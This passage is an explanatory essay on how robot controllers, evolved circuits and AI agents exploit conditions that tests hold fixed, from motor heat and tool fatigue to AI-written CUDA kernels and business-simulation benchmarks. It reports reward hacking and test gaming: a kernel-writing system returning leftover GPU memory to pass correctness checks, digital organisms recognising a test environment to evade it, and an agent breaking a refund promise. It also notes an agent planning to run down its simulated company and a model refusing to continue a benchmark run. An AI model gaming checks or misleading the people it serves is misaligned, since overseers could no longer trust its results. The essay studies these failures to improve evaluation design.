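Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, ran essentially this test on a simulated A1. The robot carried 3 kg over six metres of stairs or a 20-degree slope, 300 times on each, and each trial took about seven seconds. The ordinary controller succeeded in over 99% of trials when the motors started at 30 °C or 50 °C, but when they started at 58 °C, at least one motor overheated in about 70% of trials. On a real 650-metre outdoor course, a robot with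 the same kind of controller overheated after about five minutes, less than halfway round. The short trials had revealed this weakness almost only when the motors started hot.

A hot start can make the robot look either worse or better than it is, though. Stairs are a short burst of hard work, so a robot that overheats on them from 58 °C might still manage a route with one staircase and a long flat stretch. A tester who warms only the motors may also get too favourable a result. In the heat model that Ségas and colleagues fitted to another quadruped, the Unitree Go2, the body has about 43 times the heat capacity of a single motor. A cool body therefore keeps drawing heat out of hot motors for a long time, which a body already warmed by a long walk would not do.

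To keep the agility that Qian and colleagues had lost, Wan and colleagues left the ordinary controller unchanged and trained a second network to add corrections to its commands. Training penalized large corrections and motor heat, with the heat penalty rising steeply above about 50 °C. The combined controller finished the outdoor course in about 13 minutes, with its hottest motor below 50 °C. In the simulated trials that started at 58 °C, it cut overheating to under 10%, which would pass a test that counted only overheated motors, but it did so largely by straying from the planned path, in about 70% of trials on stairs and 45% on slopes.

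They also tried training a single network on difficult terrain with the heat penalty, and the robot ended up standing still, which preserved its motors. Any penalty on using up a resource can lead to this outcome unless the reward for the task outweighs it.

### Scoring the temperature a gait is heading for

Ségas and colleagues base their reward on predicted motor temperatures and use no temperature readings. From the torques and joint speeds, averaged over about a second, their model calculates the temperature at which each of the twelve motors would settle if the robot kept walking that way. The reward penalizes the hottest ones. They object to using the rate of warming because it depends on the motors' starting temperature as well as the quality of the gait. The same gait heats a cold motor quickly and a motor near its steady state hardly at all. The prediction responds within one gait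 cycle, so the controller can learn from short episodes about heat that takes an hour to build up.

The same calculation works as a test. From 40-second simulated walks, they predicted that the hottest motor under their ordinary controller would settle at around 91 °C with no load and 131 °C with 5 kg, while the real robot shuts down at about 86 °C. Both predictions of overheating came true:

| Real test on the Go2 | Ordinary controller | Heat-aware controller |
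|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, 5 kg load | Overheated after 19 minutes (1.1 km) | Battery empty after 174 minutes (10.0 km) |
| Factory circuit with stairs, no load | Overheated after 111 minutes (25 laps) | Battery empty after 193 minutes (47 laps) |

The ordinary controller was tested in the cooler room both times, which, if anything, gave it an advantage. On the flat floor it drew 244 watts, compared with 142 for the heat-aware controller, so the gait that overheated the motors also drained the battery faster. The heat-aware controller followed speed commands slightly less closely on stairs, by about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s.

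A policy can still exploit a predicted temperature. Moving air cools the motors, so the heat model includes the robot's speed. Ségas and colleagues fed the model the commanded speed instead of the measured speed to prevent reward hacking. With the measured speed, a robot might have lowered its predicted temperature by moving faster than commanded.

Better cooling lets a robot avoid the heat limit without changing its gait. Scientific American (2026) reported that Lightning, the humanoid robot that ran the Beijing E-Town Half Marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds that April, had liquid-cooled motors. Ségas and colleagues note that such systems add weight, cost and power consumption.

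### Wear that does not recover

Robots also wear out in ways that a pause can't repair. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot built for RL research that gradually wore holes in its feet while learning to walk. Resetting it to its starting position between runs would not have repaired the holes.

Most mechanical parts that break in service fail from fatigue, in which each load is too small to break the part but thousands of loads together open a crack. In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to use simple tools in a way that delays this kind of failure. They use a sequence of standard engineering methods to estimate the damage from one use of a tool.

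1. A stress analysis divides a computer model of the tool into many small elements. From the forces on the tool during the task, it calculates how the stress in each element rises and falls.
2. A procedure called rainflow counting turns each irregular stress history into a list of cycles, such as 10 large swings and 200 small ones.
3. A fatigue curve for the material gives the number of cycles, N, that it survives at each size of swing. The curve has the form N = a·S^(−b), where S is the size of the swing and a and b are constants of the material.
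4. Miner's rule adds up the fractions of life used. If an element goes through n₁ cycles of a size it can survive N₁ times, n₂ cycles of a size it can survive N₂ times, and so on, its damage is D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …, and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.
5. The remaining useful life, counted in further uses of the same kind, is 1/D − 1. The element with the shortest life sets the figure for the whole tool.

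Suppose each use puts the tool's weakest spot through 10 large cycles and 200 small ones, and that spot could survive 1,000 large cycles or 20,000 small ones. Each use then uses up 10/1,000 + 200/20,000 = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 of the tool's life, so the tool should last 50 uses. Ten trials would all succeed, but they would use up a fifth of the tool's life. With a technique that did a tenth of the damage, the tool would last 500 uses, and the test score would still be ten out of ten.

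The fatigue curve shows how a small change in technique can greatly affect how long a tool lasts. If b is 5, halving the stress multiplies the life by 32. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the longer tool life came mostly from changing where the tool touched the object. A policy trained only on the task used whichever part of the tool was most convenient, while the life-aware policy turned a sturdier part towards the load.

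The life-aware policy received an extra reward at the end of each successful episode, which grew with the tool's remaining life. Failed episodes did not earn this reward, because the policy could otherwise have preserved the tool by not using it. Since nobody knew in advance what counted as a good lifespan for a given tool, the reward was scaled against the range of lifespans in up to 500 recent successful episodes. A fixed scale produced less improvement on all four tools in the pushing task.

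Like the predicted motor temperature, this reward uses what happened within the episode to calculate a consequence that lies far beyond it, so no simulated tool had to break during training.

In simulation, the life-aware policy extended tool life by 1.33 to 8.01 times, depending on the tool, when the arm pushed a 2 kg cylinder across a carpet. When the arm opened a door, the policy extended the lives of the two tools it used by 4.61 and 6.49 times. Wu and colleagues also give a figure of 12.54 times in their introduction, but it matches none of their reported results, so 8.01 is the better figure to use.

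They then had a real arm repeat the tasks with 3D-printed plastic tools until the tools broke. They had cut small notches in the tools to speed up failure. The counts are averages over three trials:

| Task and tool | Successful uses, trained on the task alone | Successful uses, trained on tool life as well |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
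| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

"Over" means the trials ended before the tool broke, so the true gain in those two rows could be larger. Three trials is a small sample for measuring a lifetime, but the differences are large compared with the spread between trials. Even with the notches, an evaluator who stopped after 200 uses would have seen no tool break in any row.

Sometimes the aim is to make a part last for a set time rather than as long as possible. Jha, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, simulated an electric motor whose shaft would wear out after 3.4 seconds at full load, and trained a controller to make it last 9 seconds. At every step, the controller lost reward for any gap between the shaft's predicted remaining life and the time left until the planned end, which encouraged it to wear the shaft out on schedule. This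 suits a mission with a fixed length. The reward had no term for useful work, so the experiment shows that a controller can pace wear but doesn't show how much output is lost as a result.

### Where the predictions fail

The load is the weakest part of the tool estimate. The stress analysis needs the force at every contact, which a simulator supplies but a working robot usually cannot measure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't update the estimate of remaining life on a real robot as it works. They also tried a rougher substitute, minimizing the torque at the robot's wrist. This lengthened the life of three tools but did poorly on the fourth, because a small force in the wrong place can still concentrate stress at a weak point.

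The gap between simulation and reality can be large. For the second tool in the door task, the predicted gain was 6.49 times, but the measured gain was 1.6 times. The notches in the real tools may account for part of the difference. The model was better at predicting where a tool would break than when it would break. In the real tests, most fractures occurred close to the spots with the shortest predicted life.

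Miner's rule also introduces error because it ignores the order of loads. In tests on metals, heavy loads followed by light ones tend to break a part sooner than the rule predicts, and the reverse order can make it last longer. Blacha (2021), in *Non-Linear Probabilistic Modification of Miner's Rule for Damage Accumulation*, notes that the order of loading, notches and unusual environments can scatter the results by a factor of three or more. A predicted life of 50 uses might turn out to be 17 or 150. A damage total of 1 is also closer to a typical breaking point than to a safe limit. For one steel Blacha examined, the life given by the standard curve corresponded to a 63% chance of failure.

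Thermal models are more accurate, partly because motors have temperature sensors to check them against. Ségas and colleagues built a model that was off by less than 1 °C on average over 21 runs they had not used to fit it. But a model can fit the temperatures well with the wrong physical values, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and cooling rate would leave its predictions unchanged. When they fitted their model to temperatures alone, it put the robot's idle power at 18 watts instead of the measured 44, and its predictions for new runs got worse. They fixed this by measuring the electrical power separately.

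None of these models covers the whole machine. The tool model ignores the robot's gearboxes and the door handle, so straining the arm to spare the tool would not lower the reward. Müller and colleagues plausibly expect the softer footsteps they trained into Olaf to reduce wear, but they measured a 13.5-decibel drop in noise, not wear.

The damage estimate also assumes that the robot will keep using the tool in the same way. As a tool weakens, the safest place to put the load may change. Wu and colleagues point out that their policy, which they trained once and then fixed, cannot detect this.

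## Solutions that work only under passing conditions

A solution that uses up no resources can still fail when conditions change, for example when a login expires or the room gets colder. Running the test for longer doesn't expose this weakness if the conditions stay the same throughout.

Evolution, RL and agents that edit a program until it passes its tests are all guided only by test scores. If a condition never varies during testing, relying on it doesn't lower a solution's score. Relying on it often helps because the solution can be simpler, as with the networks that ate every other item.

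Suppose solution A scores 100 in the test room and 20 anywhere else, while B scores 90 everywhere. A search that runs only in the test room will pick A. If the test room's conditions hold for a share p of later use, which can't be estimated from the test scores, A averages 20 + 80p and beats B only when p is above 87.5%.

### Thompson's circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, ran an evolutionary search on a real chip, the Xilinx XC6216. This chip is a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid, where 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and which signals it passed to its four neighbours.

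The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial with a clock, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. Many people thought the task impossible, since a cell responds within a few nanoseconds and the periods the circuit had to distinguish were roughly 100,000 times longer.

To score a candidate, the equipment played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a new random order every time. It added up the output voltage over each burst and calculated

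fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of readings for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of readings for the 10 kHz bursts) |

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit would score zero if it only connected its input to its output. The formula gives a higher score for a larger difference in average voltage between the two tones, however the circuit produces it.

The search started with 50 random circuits. In each generation it kept the best one and replaced the rest with recombined and mutated copies of high scorers. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks in total.

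To find out which cells mattered, Thompson forced them one at a time to a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so a wiring diagram would not have shown that the circuit depended on them. One computed a result that was not sent to any other cell, yet holding that result constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

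During evolution the chip's case had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. When the chip was hot, its output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped from the correct 5 volts to 0. When it was cold, its output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped from the correct 0 volts to 5. The circuit had no clock, so its only timing reference was the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature.

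Thompson also loaded the circuit into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. At five seconds per candidate, those generations would take about seven hours. The results show that the circuit depended mildly on the region where it evolved. The experiment did not include a second chip, so it does not show how badly the circuit would have done on another one.

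Restarting the chip would not have revealed any of this, because the equipment already reset it before every trial. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

### Programs that recognized the test

Varying the conditions does not always remove the problem. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop computer programs that copy themselves, mutate, and compete from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

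Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs drawn from the same distribution as in the normal environment. The programs then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards.

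Repeating the trial would have helped. If a program makes that choice independently each time, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten trials. Ofria instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleted any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### Answers left in memory

AI-written software can depend on conditions that the test creates. KernelBench is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems write kernels, small programs that perform one calculation on a graphics processor (GPU). The AI system receives a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a faster one with the same output.

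In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported speedups of up to 381 times, but outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the gains. The corrected version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* credits a Twitter user with helping to find that the system had cheated. It says the system used "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" to avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". A public statement from the company, quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, includes an apology and says this happened "in a number of cases", but neither account gives a count.

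The company's wording does not explain the exploit. Halfacree reports that the system reused results from an earlier PyTorch run, and other evaluators describe the same trick on the same benchmark. It works roughly like this:

1. The test software runs the reference program, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory.
2. The memory manager later marks that block as free but doesn't erase it.
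3. The AI-written program requests a block of the same size for its own output and receives the same one.
4. The program computes nothing and returns the block with the old answer still in it.
5. The test software finds a perfect match, delivered in almost no time.

*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, reports removing one result that was far too fast and probably came from this kind of reuse. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists this reuse among common exploits. In real use, nobody would run the slow reference program first, so the fast one would return whatever happened to be in memory.

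Sakana's team had checked its top kernels on a range of inputs, but that can't catch this trick, because the reference program computes a new correct answer for each input. Repeating the whole test on a new machine doesn't help either, because the test recreates the condition the trick depends on. The tester has to stop the AI-written program from using the reference program's results, for example by running the AI-written program first or by filling free memory with nonsense values. *KernelZero* (2026), a newer system for generating kernels, isolates samples from one another and gives the reference and the generated program separate copies of the inputs.

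The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also recommends comparing a program's running time with the minimum the hardware allows, which requires no second run. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the relevant number format, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. A program that finishes sooner cannot have done the full calculation. But the minimum assumes perfect use of the hardware, so a program that skips only part of the calculation could still take longer than that.

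It is unclear how often the memory trick inflated Sakana's results. In a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that their average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times once they excluded flawed tasks. That drop reflects problems such as needlessly slow reference programs and outputs that barely vary, so it can't be used to estimate the memory trick's effect.

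### Changing the conditions on purpose

Each of these tests removes or changes something that the solution may be relying on.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cold restart: stop everything and start again from saved files | Data held only in memory; a background program the agent started by hand | Anything stored on disk; anything the start-up procedure recreates |
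| Removing cached state: delete temporary files and overwrite reused memory | Answers left over from an earlier run | Caches the tester doesn't know about |
| Fresh machine: install from the written instructions | Missing packages; settings or quirks of one computer | Anything both machines share, such as the date or a web service |
| Changed temperature, load or input | Dependence on the quantity that changed | Dependence on anything the tester held constant |
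| Later re-run: repeat the test after days or months | Expired logins and certificates; changes to outside services | Changes that come later still |

Suppose an agent has to set up a nightly sales report. It logs in to the sales database by hand, and the login lasts 24 hours. A test an hour later passes, but the report will fail once the login expires. A cold restart will expose the problem if it ends the login session. If the agent saved the session to disk, however, the problem will only show up when the report is re-run after the login expires. Moving the computer's clock forward is quicker than waiting, but the database server uses its own clock and may still accept the login.

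A software update can stop a solution from working. The start-up Wafer describes a faulty AI-written kernel that exceeded the limit on a GPU's shared memory and read whatever was at the addresses beyond it. Version 6.4 of ROCm, AMD's software for running programs on GPUs, allowed this, but version 7 rejects such requests. Wafer caught the kernel even on the old version by running it repeatedly and requiring the outputs to match bit for bit. It also cleared cached memory between timing runs, because stale data could have made the outputs agree. Some correct GPU programs would fail the bit-for-bit test, since they add numbers in a varying order and their results differ slightly in the last digits.

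Changing one condition at a time can also miss effects that add up. When Thompson held certain cells constant one by one, each change did too little harm for the automatic test to detect, but together they made the circuit noticeably worse. A server might likewise keep working in high heat or under heavy traffic, but not under both at once.

Re-runs are hard to interpret because the baseline may have changed too. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), which compares its results with Sakana's published kernels, notes that newer versions of PyTorch and CUDA can change the speed of the reference program. If a kernel takes 2 milliseconds and the reference takes 4, the speedup is 2. If an update cuts the reference to 2.5 milliseconds, the speedup falls to 1.25 even though the kernel is as fast as before. Testers can avoid this confusion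 by recording actual running times and keeping a frozen copy of the original set-up. If a solution that now fails still works in the frozen copy, an update probably broke it. If it fails there too, the cause is more likely the date, the hardware or an outside service.

### When dependence is acceptable

Every solution depends on some conditions, so a tester who keeps changing them will eventually break it. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a standard that was too strict. Language models judging AI-written kernels flagged some that had the benchmark's exact input sizes built in, because the judges' instructions required programs to work for arbitrary inputs. These kernels were correct for the stated problem, and a human engineer would also have built in the sizes because doing so lets the GPU run the kernels faster.

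When Lange, Sun and colleagues tried their kernels for fixed input sizes on new sizes, those for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex block kept theirs. Whether the loss matters depends on how the owner plans to use the kernel. METR calculated that having OpenAI's o3-mini optimize a program paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of running time on an H100. A company that will run one model at one input size for a month can therefore save much more than it spent on optimization, even if the kernel is useless for anything else.

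The cost of replacing a solution that stops working also matters. Lange, Sun and colleagues report that producing a kernel costs about $5 in model fees and takes under two hours on four GPUs. With kernels this easy to produce, writing a new one after every major update may make more sense than requiring one that survives them all.

A reasonable test covers the changes the owner expects during the intended period of use and checks that the solution fails visibly outside the conditions it supports. For example, a kernel should reject an input size it does not support. The error is a nuisance, but returning leftover memory as the answer can corrupt every result computed from it.

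If the test-room conditions hold 95% of the time, solution A averages 96 and B averages 90, so rejecting A for its fragility would be a mistake. An owner who can detect when the conditions change could average 99.5 by using A while they hold and B the rest of the time.

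## Budgets and shared stocks in long simulations

A simulated business can run for a year or more without a reset, so an agent that neglects its customers in March has fewer of them in June. But most of these simulations score only money, so other stocks can run down unnoticed.

### Five hundred days in charge of a company

CEO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues at Princeton released in June 2026, gives an agent $1 million and a fictional software company. The agent writes Python programs to set prices, advertising, customer support, product development and computing capacity. Customers pay every 30 days and renew only if the product still seems good enough for the price. Competitors keep improving their products, which raises customers' expectations. A company that runs out of cash goes bankrupt. Otherwise, its score is the cash it holds at the end.

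Sixteen models each ran the company three times. Every run used the same random seed, which fixes the simulator's chance events, so differences between one model's runs should come mostly from its own decisions.

| Model | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs | Course of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | Down to about $626,000 by day 30, then grew; still had customers in the final week |
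| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | Fastest early growth; no customers by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | Large early customer base; lost all of it partway through |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | Survived, but lost almost two-thirds of its money |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | Reached $6.58 million partway, then lost nearly all of it |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt after 59 days |

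The best runs flatter the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190.

A simple program with fixed rules and no language model finished with $15.76 million, more than any agent. It sells to a single group of customers at fixed prices, and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them and $750 a day on advertising. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Chen and colleagues picked the program as the best of 24 variants on the same seed, and it always advertises on the most effective channel, which the agents had to discover. But its rules don't depend on the end date, so a company in this simulation can outscore every agent without treating its customers differently as the end approaches.

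These rankings have changed once. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* covers the first version of the results, in which Claude models reached up to $47.15 million and three models, including GPT-5.5, beat the fixed rules. In that version, one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two runs. The figures in the table come from the revised paper.

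### What the final balance leaves out

Customers and reputation count towards the score only through the cash they bring in by day 500. An agent could exploit this with advertisements inside the product, which bring in money every day but make the product more annoying. Customers decide whether to leave only when a bill arrives. If a customer pays on day 480, the next bill would arrive on day 510, so the agent could fill the product with advertisements and ignore complaints for the last 20 days without losing any of that customer's payments within the test.

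A company with $11 million and thousands of paying customers therefore gets the same score as one with $11 million and no customers.

Counting the remaining customers helps, but it isn't enough. On day 469 of its best run, Fable 5 had 7,061 customers and $12.59 million, and it wrote a script to forecast its final weeks. In the script's central scenario, the next week would bring in about $290,000 in subscriptions and cost about $240,000 in computing, leaving a profit of $8,500 after other costs. The script had no entries for advertising or product development and assumed no new customers. It also cut weekly operations spending, which pays for handling complaints and preventing outages, from $35,000 to $7,000 by the last week.

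So in the one top run where the company kept its customers, the agent was also planning to run the company down. This was reasonable, because the agent knew when the simulation would end. But even if that $8,500 weekly profit had continued for a year, it would have added only $442,000, less than 4% of the cash in the bank, so the remaining customers may have been worth little to a new owner.

GPT-5.6 Sol's best run looks more like a company that an agent drained for cash, and Chen and colleagues describe its customer base as gradually winding down. But a customer who left by day 420 would otherwise have been billed at least twice more before day 500, and an agent trying to extract as much money as possible would have wanted those payments. Perhaps those customers had come to cost more than they paid, which is plausible given Fable 5's thin margins. Otherwise, the agent gave up income for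 no reason. The final balance is consistent with both explanations.

Opus 4.8 seems to have lost its customers rather than used them up to raise cash. On day 231 it checked renewals among about 16,000 customers billed in the same week of the month and found that about 13,700 had cancelled. Its total customer count reached zero only after that. The renewal figures don't show why customers left. The agent may have neglected them, or competitors may have raised their expectations faster than the agent improved the product. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need to know how many customers a steadier policy kept in the same market.

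Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version and told the agents to maximize cash over that shorter period. No model finished with more than its starting $1 million. The researchers take this as evidence that the models are weak at coordinating decisions even for a short-term goal.

The result is not evidence for or against depletion, because after 50 days a company has had time to collect only one or two payments from each customer and has built up little goodwill to exploit. Even Fable 5's best long run was well below $1 million on day 30, because growth costs money before it earns any. A better test would give the agent an established company with loyal customers and tell it that either 50 or 500 days remained. If the agent neglected its customers only when told that 50 days remained, the short horizon would be the likely cause.

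### What a bankruptcy shows

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. CEO-Bench counts cash, so these agents failed the test rather than passing it by using up a resource.

The details also point to weak management rather than profitable exploitation of customers. Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt in all three runs, after 137 days on average, losing about $7,300 a day. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 all spent less of their advertising money on the best channel than random choice would have. They were also much worse than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 at forecasting their cash four weeks ahead.

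GPT-5.5's best run is the hardest to classify. It rose to $6.58 million and then collapsed; if the test had stopped at the peak, GPT-5.5 would have ranked third. Depletion would produce this pattern, and GPT-5.5 may have earned the money by wearing out its customers. But it may also have built a sound company and then failed to keep up with competitors.

Occasional mistakes can produce the same curve if the agent can't recover from them. If each step succeeds with probability r, an agent completes H dependent steps with probability r^H. At r = 0.99, that is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on artificial tasks in which every step depended on the one before. One, Qwen2.5-72B, completed every four-step chain but only 13% of sixteen-step chains.

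Most of those models are far weaker than the ones in CEO-Bench, so the percentages are poor evidence about current agents. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also unreliable. The paper gives an average r of 0.61 and projects 42% success over eight steps, but the formula gives 2%. The experiment still shows that performance can start out perfect and then collapse in a task with no resource to use up.

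To count as a winning strategy of depletion, a business run would have to show all of the following:

- The agent scored higher than it would have under the best policy it could have found for keeping the company healthy.
- Something the score left out, such as customers or reputation, ended in worse condition than under that healthier policy.
- The agent's own actions caused the damage and brought in the extra money.
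- A competent manager who took over afterwards could not restore the earlier income at a reasonable cost.

No published CEO-Bench run clearly meets all four conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run comes closest because it ended with a high score and no customers. However, it earned less than both Fable 5 and the fixed rules. That doesn't quite rule out the first condition, because Sol might have earned even less by trying to keep its customers. Chen and colleagues published the records of all their runs, so anyone can check which decisions came before the customers left.

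In some simulations, agents clearly do best by looking after a stock. *YC Bench* gives an agent $200,000 to run a company, and only three of twelve models increased it: Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4. Each finished with more than $1 million on average and never went bankrupt. The top models concentrated on one or two clients early on, and each success built trust that reduced the work later jobs required. Many of the other models went bankrupt in two of their three runs. An agent that goes bankrupt in *YC Bench* is more likely to have never built up trust than to have used it up for profit.

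### Vending machines and online shops

Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices, restock and pay a daily fee. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, says this version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who ask for refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Unsold stock doesn't count toward the score, so a sensible agent lets its stock run low in the last few days.

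Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $206 a day once it was running, or roughly $63,000 over the year. Agents have earned much less. Fable 5 averaged about $5,700. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, which promised a customer a refund and never paid it.

The highest figure for a newer model is Claude Opus 5's average of $11,182 at the end of a year competing against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That result isn't directly comparable with those of agents that ran their machines alone, because competition can take away customers or push prices down.

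An agent that earns $11,182 makes less than a fifth of what good management could bring in. Keeping a few dollars from a refund does deplete goodwill, but it can account for only a small part of the result. The agent could gain much more from cheaper suppliers and better prices.

*MerchantBench* (2026) is a better test of delayed costs. The agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days, with products based on 98,843 real listings, and has 26 tools for buying stock, setting prices, following orders and managing cash. It learns about supplier problems promptly, but refunds, bad reviews and penalties arrive later. An agent that sells a shoddy product sees the income first and has to connect the complaints to a decision it made weeks before.

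The benchmark tested eight models under two agent frameworks, for a total of 48 year-long runs. The best combination of model and framework finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Agents gradually stopped acting, paid attention to fewer parts of the business, ignored delayed feedback, or wrote false assumptions into their notes and then relied on them. Of these failures, only ignoring delayed feedback resembles depletion, and it can happen without a profitable strategy, since an agent that keeps selling a product customers return is usually losing money on it.

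An AI can still exploit the year-end cut-off by making sales that will be refunded after it. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a day at $20 each, and 15% of buyers receive a refund 30 days later. At the end of the year, the shop still has $9,000 in refunds to pay. A score based on net assets would include them only if the accounts already deducted expected refunds.

### Whether agents know what they have left

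An agent that meant to use up a budget by a particular date would need to know roughly how fast it was spending. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models in *BAGEN*. They recorded complete attempts at a task, then replayed each one, turn by turn, to the model that had made it. At each point the model had to give a range for how much more budget it would need to finish, or declare the task impossible.

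The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, searching for information and fixing software, with budgets that limited text or turns. A fourth task was a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space. These limits interact because extra stock can raise sales but takes up space, and borrowing provides cash now but has to be repaid.

On every task, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On attempts that eventually failed, they usually still rated the task feasible after using 60% of the budget, and didn't warn of failure until the last fifth. In the warehouse task, the correct figure fell within Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated range 50.2% of the time, the best result, and within Claude Sonnet 4.6's range 17.3% of the time.

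Lin and colleagues also compared the warehouse estimates with a simple calculation that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. If an agent has spent $30,000 in the first 3 of 12 turns, the calculation predicts another $90,000. The models usually predicted storage space better than this method did, but the simple calculation was often about as good for money, so an owner shouldn't rely on the agent to warn them before the cash runs out.

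Late warnings can still save money. Stopping an attempt once the model declared it impossible cut the text processed on failed attempts by 28% to 64%, but also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Task performance correlated only weakly with accuracy at predicting resource use (about 0.35), so a high score is poor evidence that an agent understood the resources it was using.

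Agents may also fail to adjust when the budget changes. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 304 tasks in which every action has a price, such as 18 units for a local search and 260 for a deep research tool. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. GPT-5.4, by contrast, never used the research tool on the 115 questions that needed it. When the budget grew enough to cover the expensive tool, GPT-5.4's use of it rose only from 0% to 3%. These results show weak budgeting, but the overspending does not show that the models planned to exhaust the budget.

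### A fishery that five agents share

A stock shared by several agents can run out even if each agent makes a sensible choice for itself. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, five agents fish from a pool that holds up to 100 units. Each round, every agent privately decides how much to take, and the remainder then doubles, up to 100. If fewer than 5 units remain, the pool collapses permanently. The group can take 50 units, or 10 per agent, from a full pool every round indefinitely. Two other versions use the same rules for a pasture and a polluted river.

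The experiments in *Theory of Scene* used five copies of one small model, Qwen3.5-35B. The copies could not communicate, and only the instructions on how to reason differed between groups. The table gives the average share of a 12-round game that the pool lasted.

| Reasoning instructions | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 47% | 21% | 12% |
| Predict the others and respond | 63% | 20% | 14% |
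| Form and test theories about the others | 81% | 36% | 23% |
| Reject choices that rest on an arbitrary convention | 84% | 50% | 44% |
| Work out a fair division from the shared situation | 99% | 72% | 85% |

The total harvest can hide these differences. In the pasture, groups that rejected arbitrary conventions lost the pool much sooner than groups that worked out a division, but their average harvests were almost the same, at 257 and 254 units.

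The groups in the first two rows tended to fail for different reasons. In the pasture, agents with the simplest instructions often worked out correctly that half the pool would grow back, but then made an arithmetic mistake: each asked for that half as if it were the only one grazing, so five agents requested 250 units from a pool of 100. Agents that predicted what the others would do expected heavy grazing and tried to get their share first. This is closer to a depletion strategy, since each agent has a reason to take more while it can, but the group ends up with much less than it would have with restraint.

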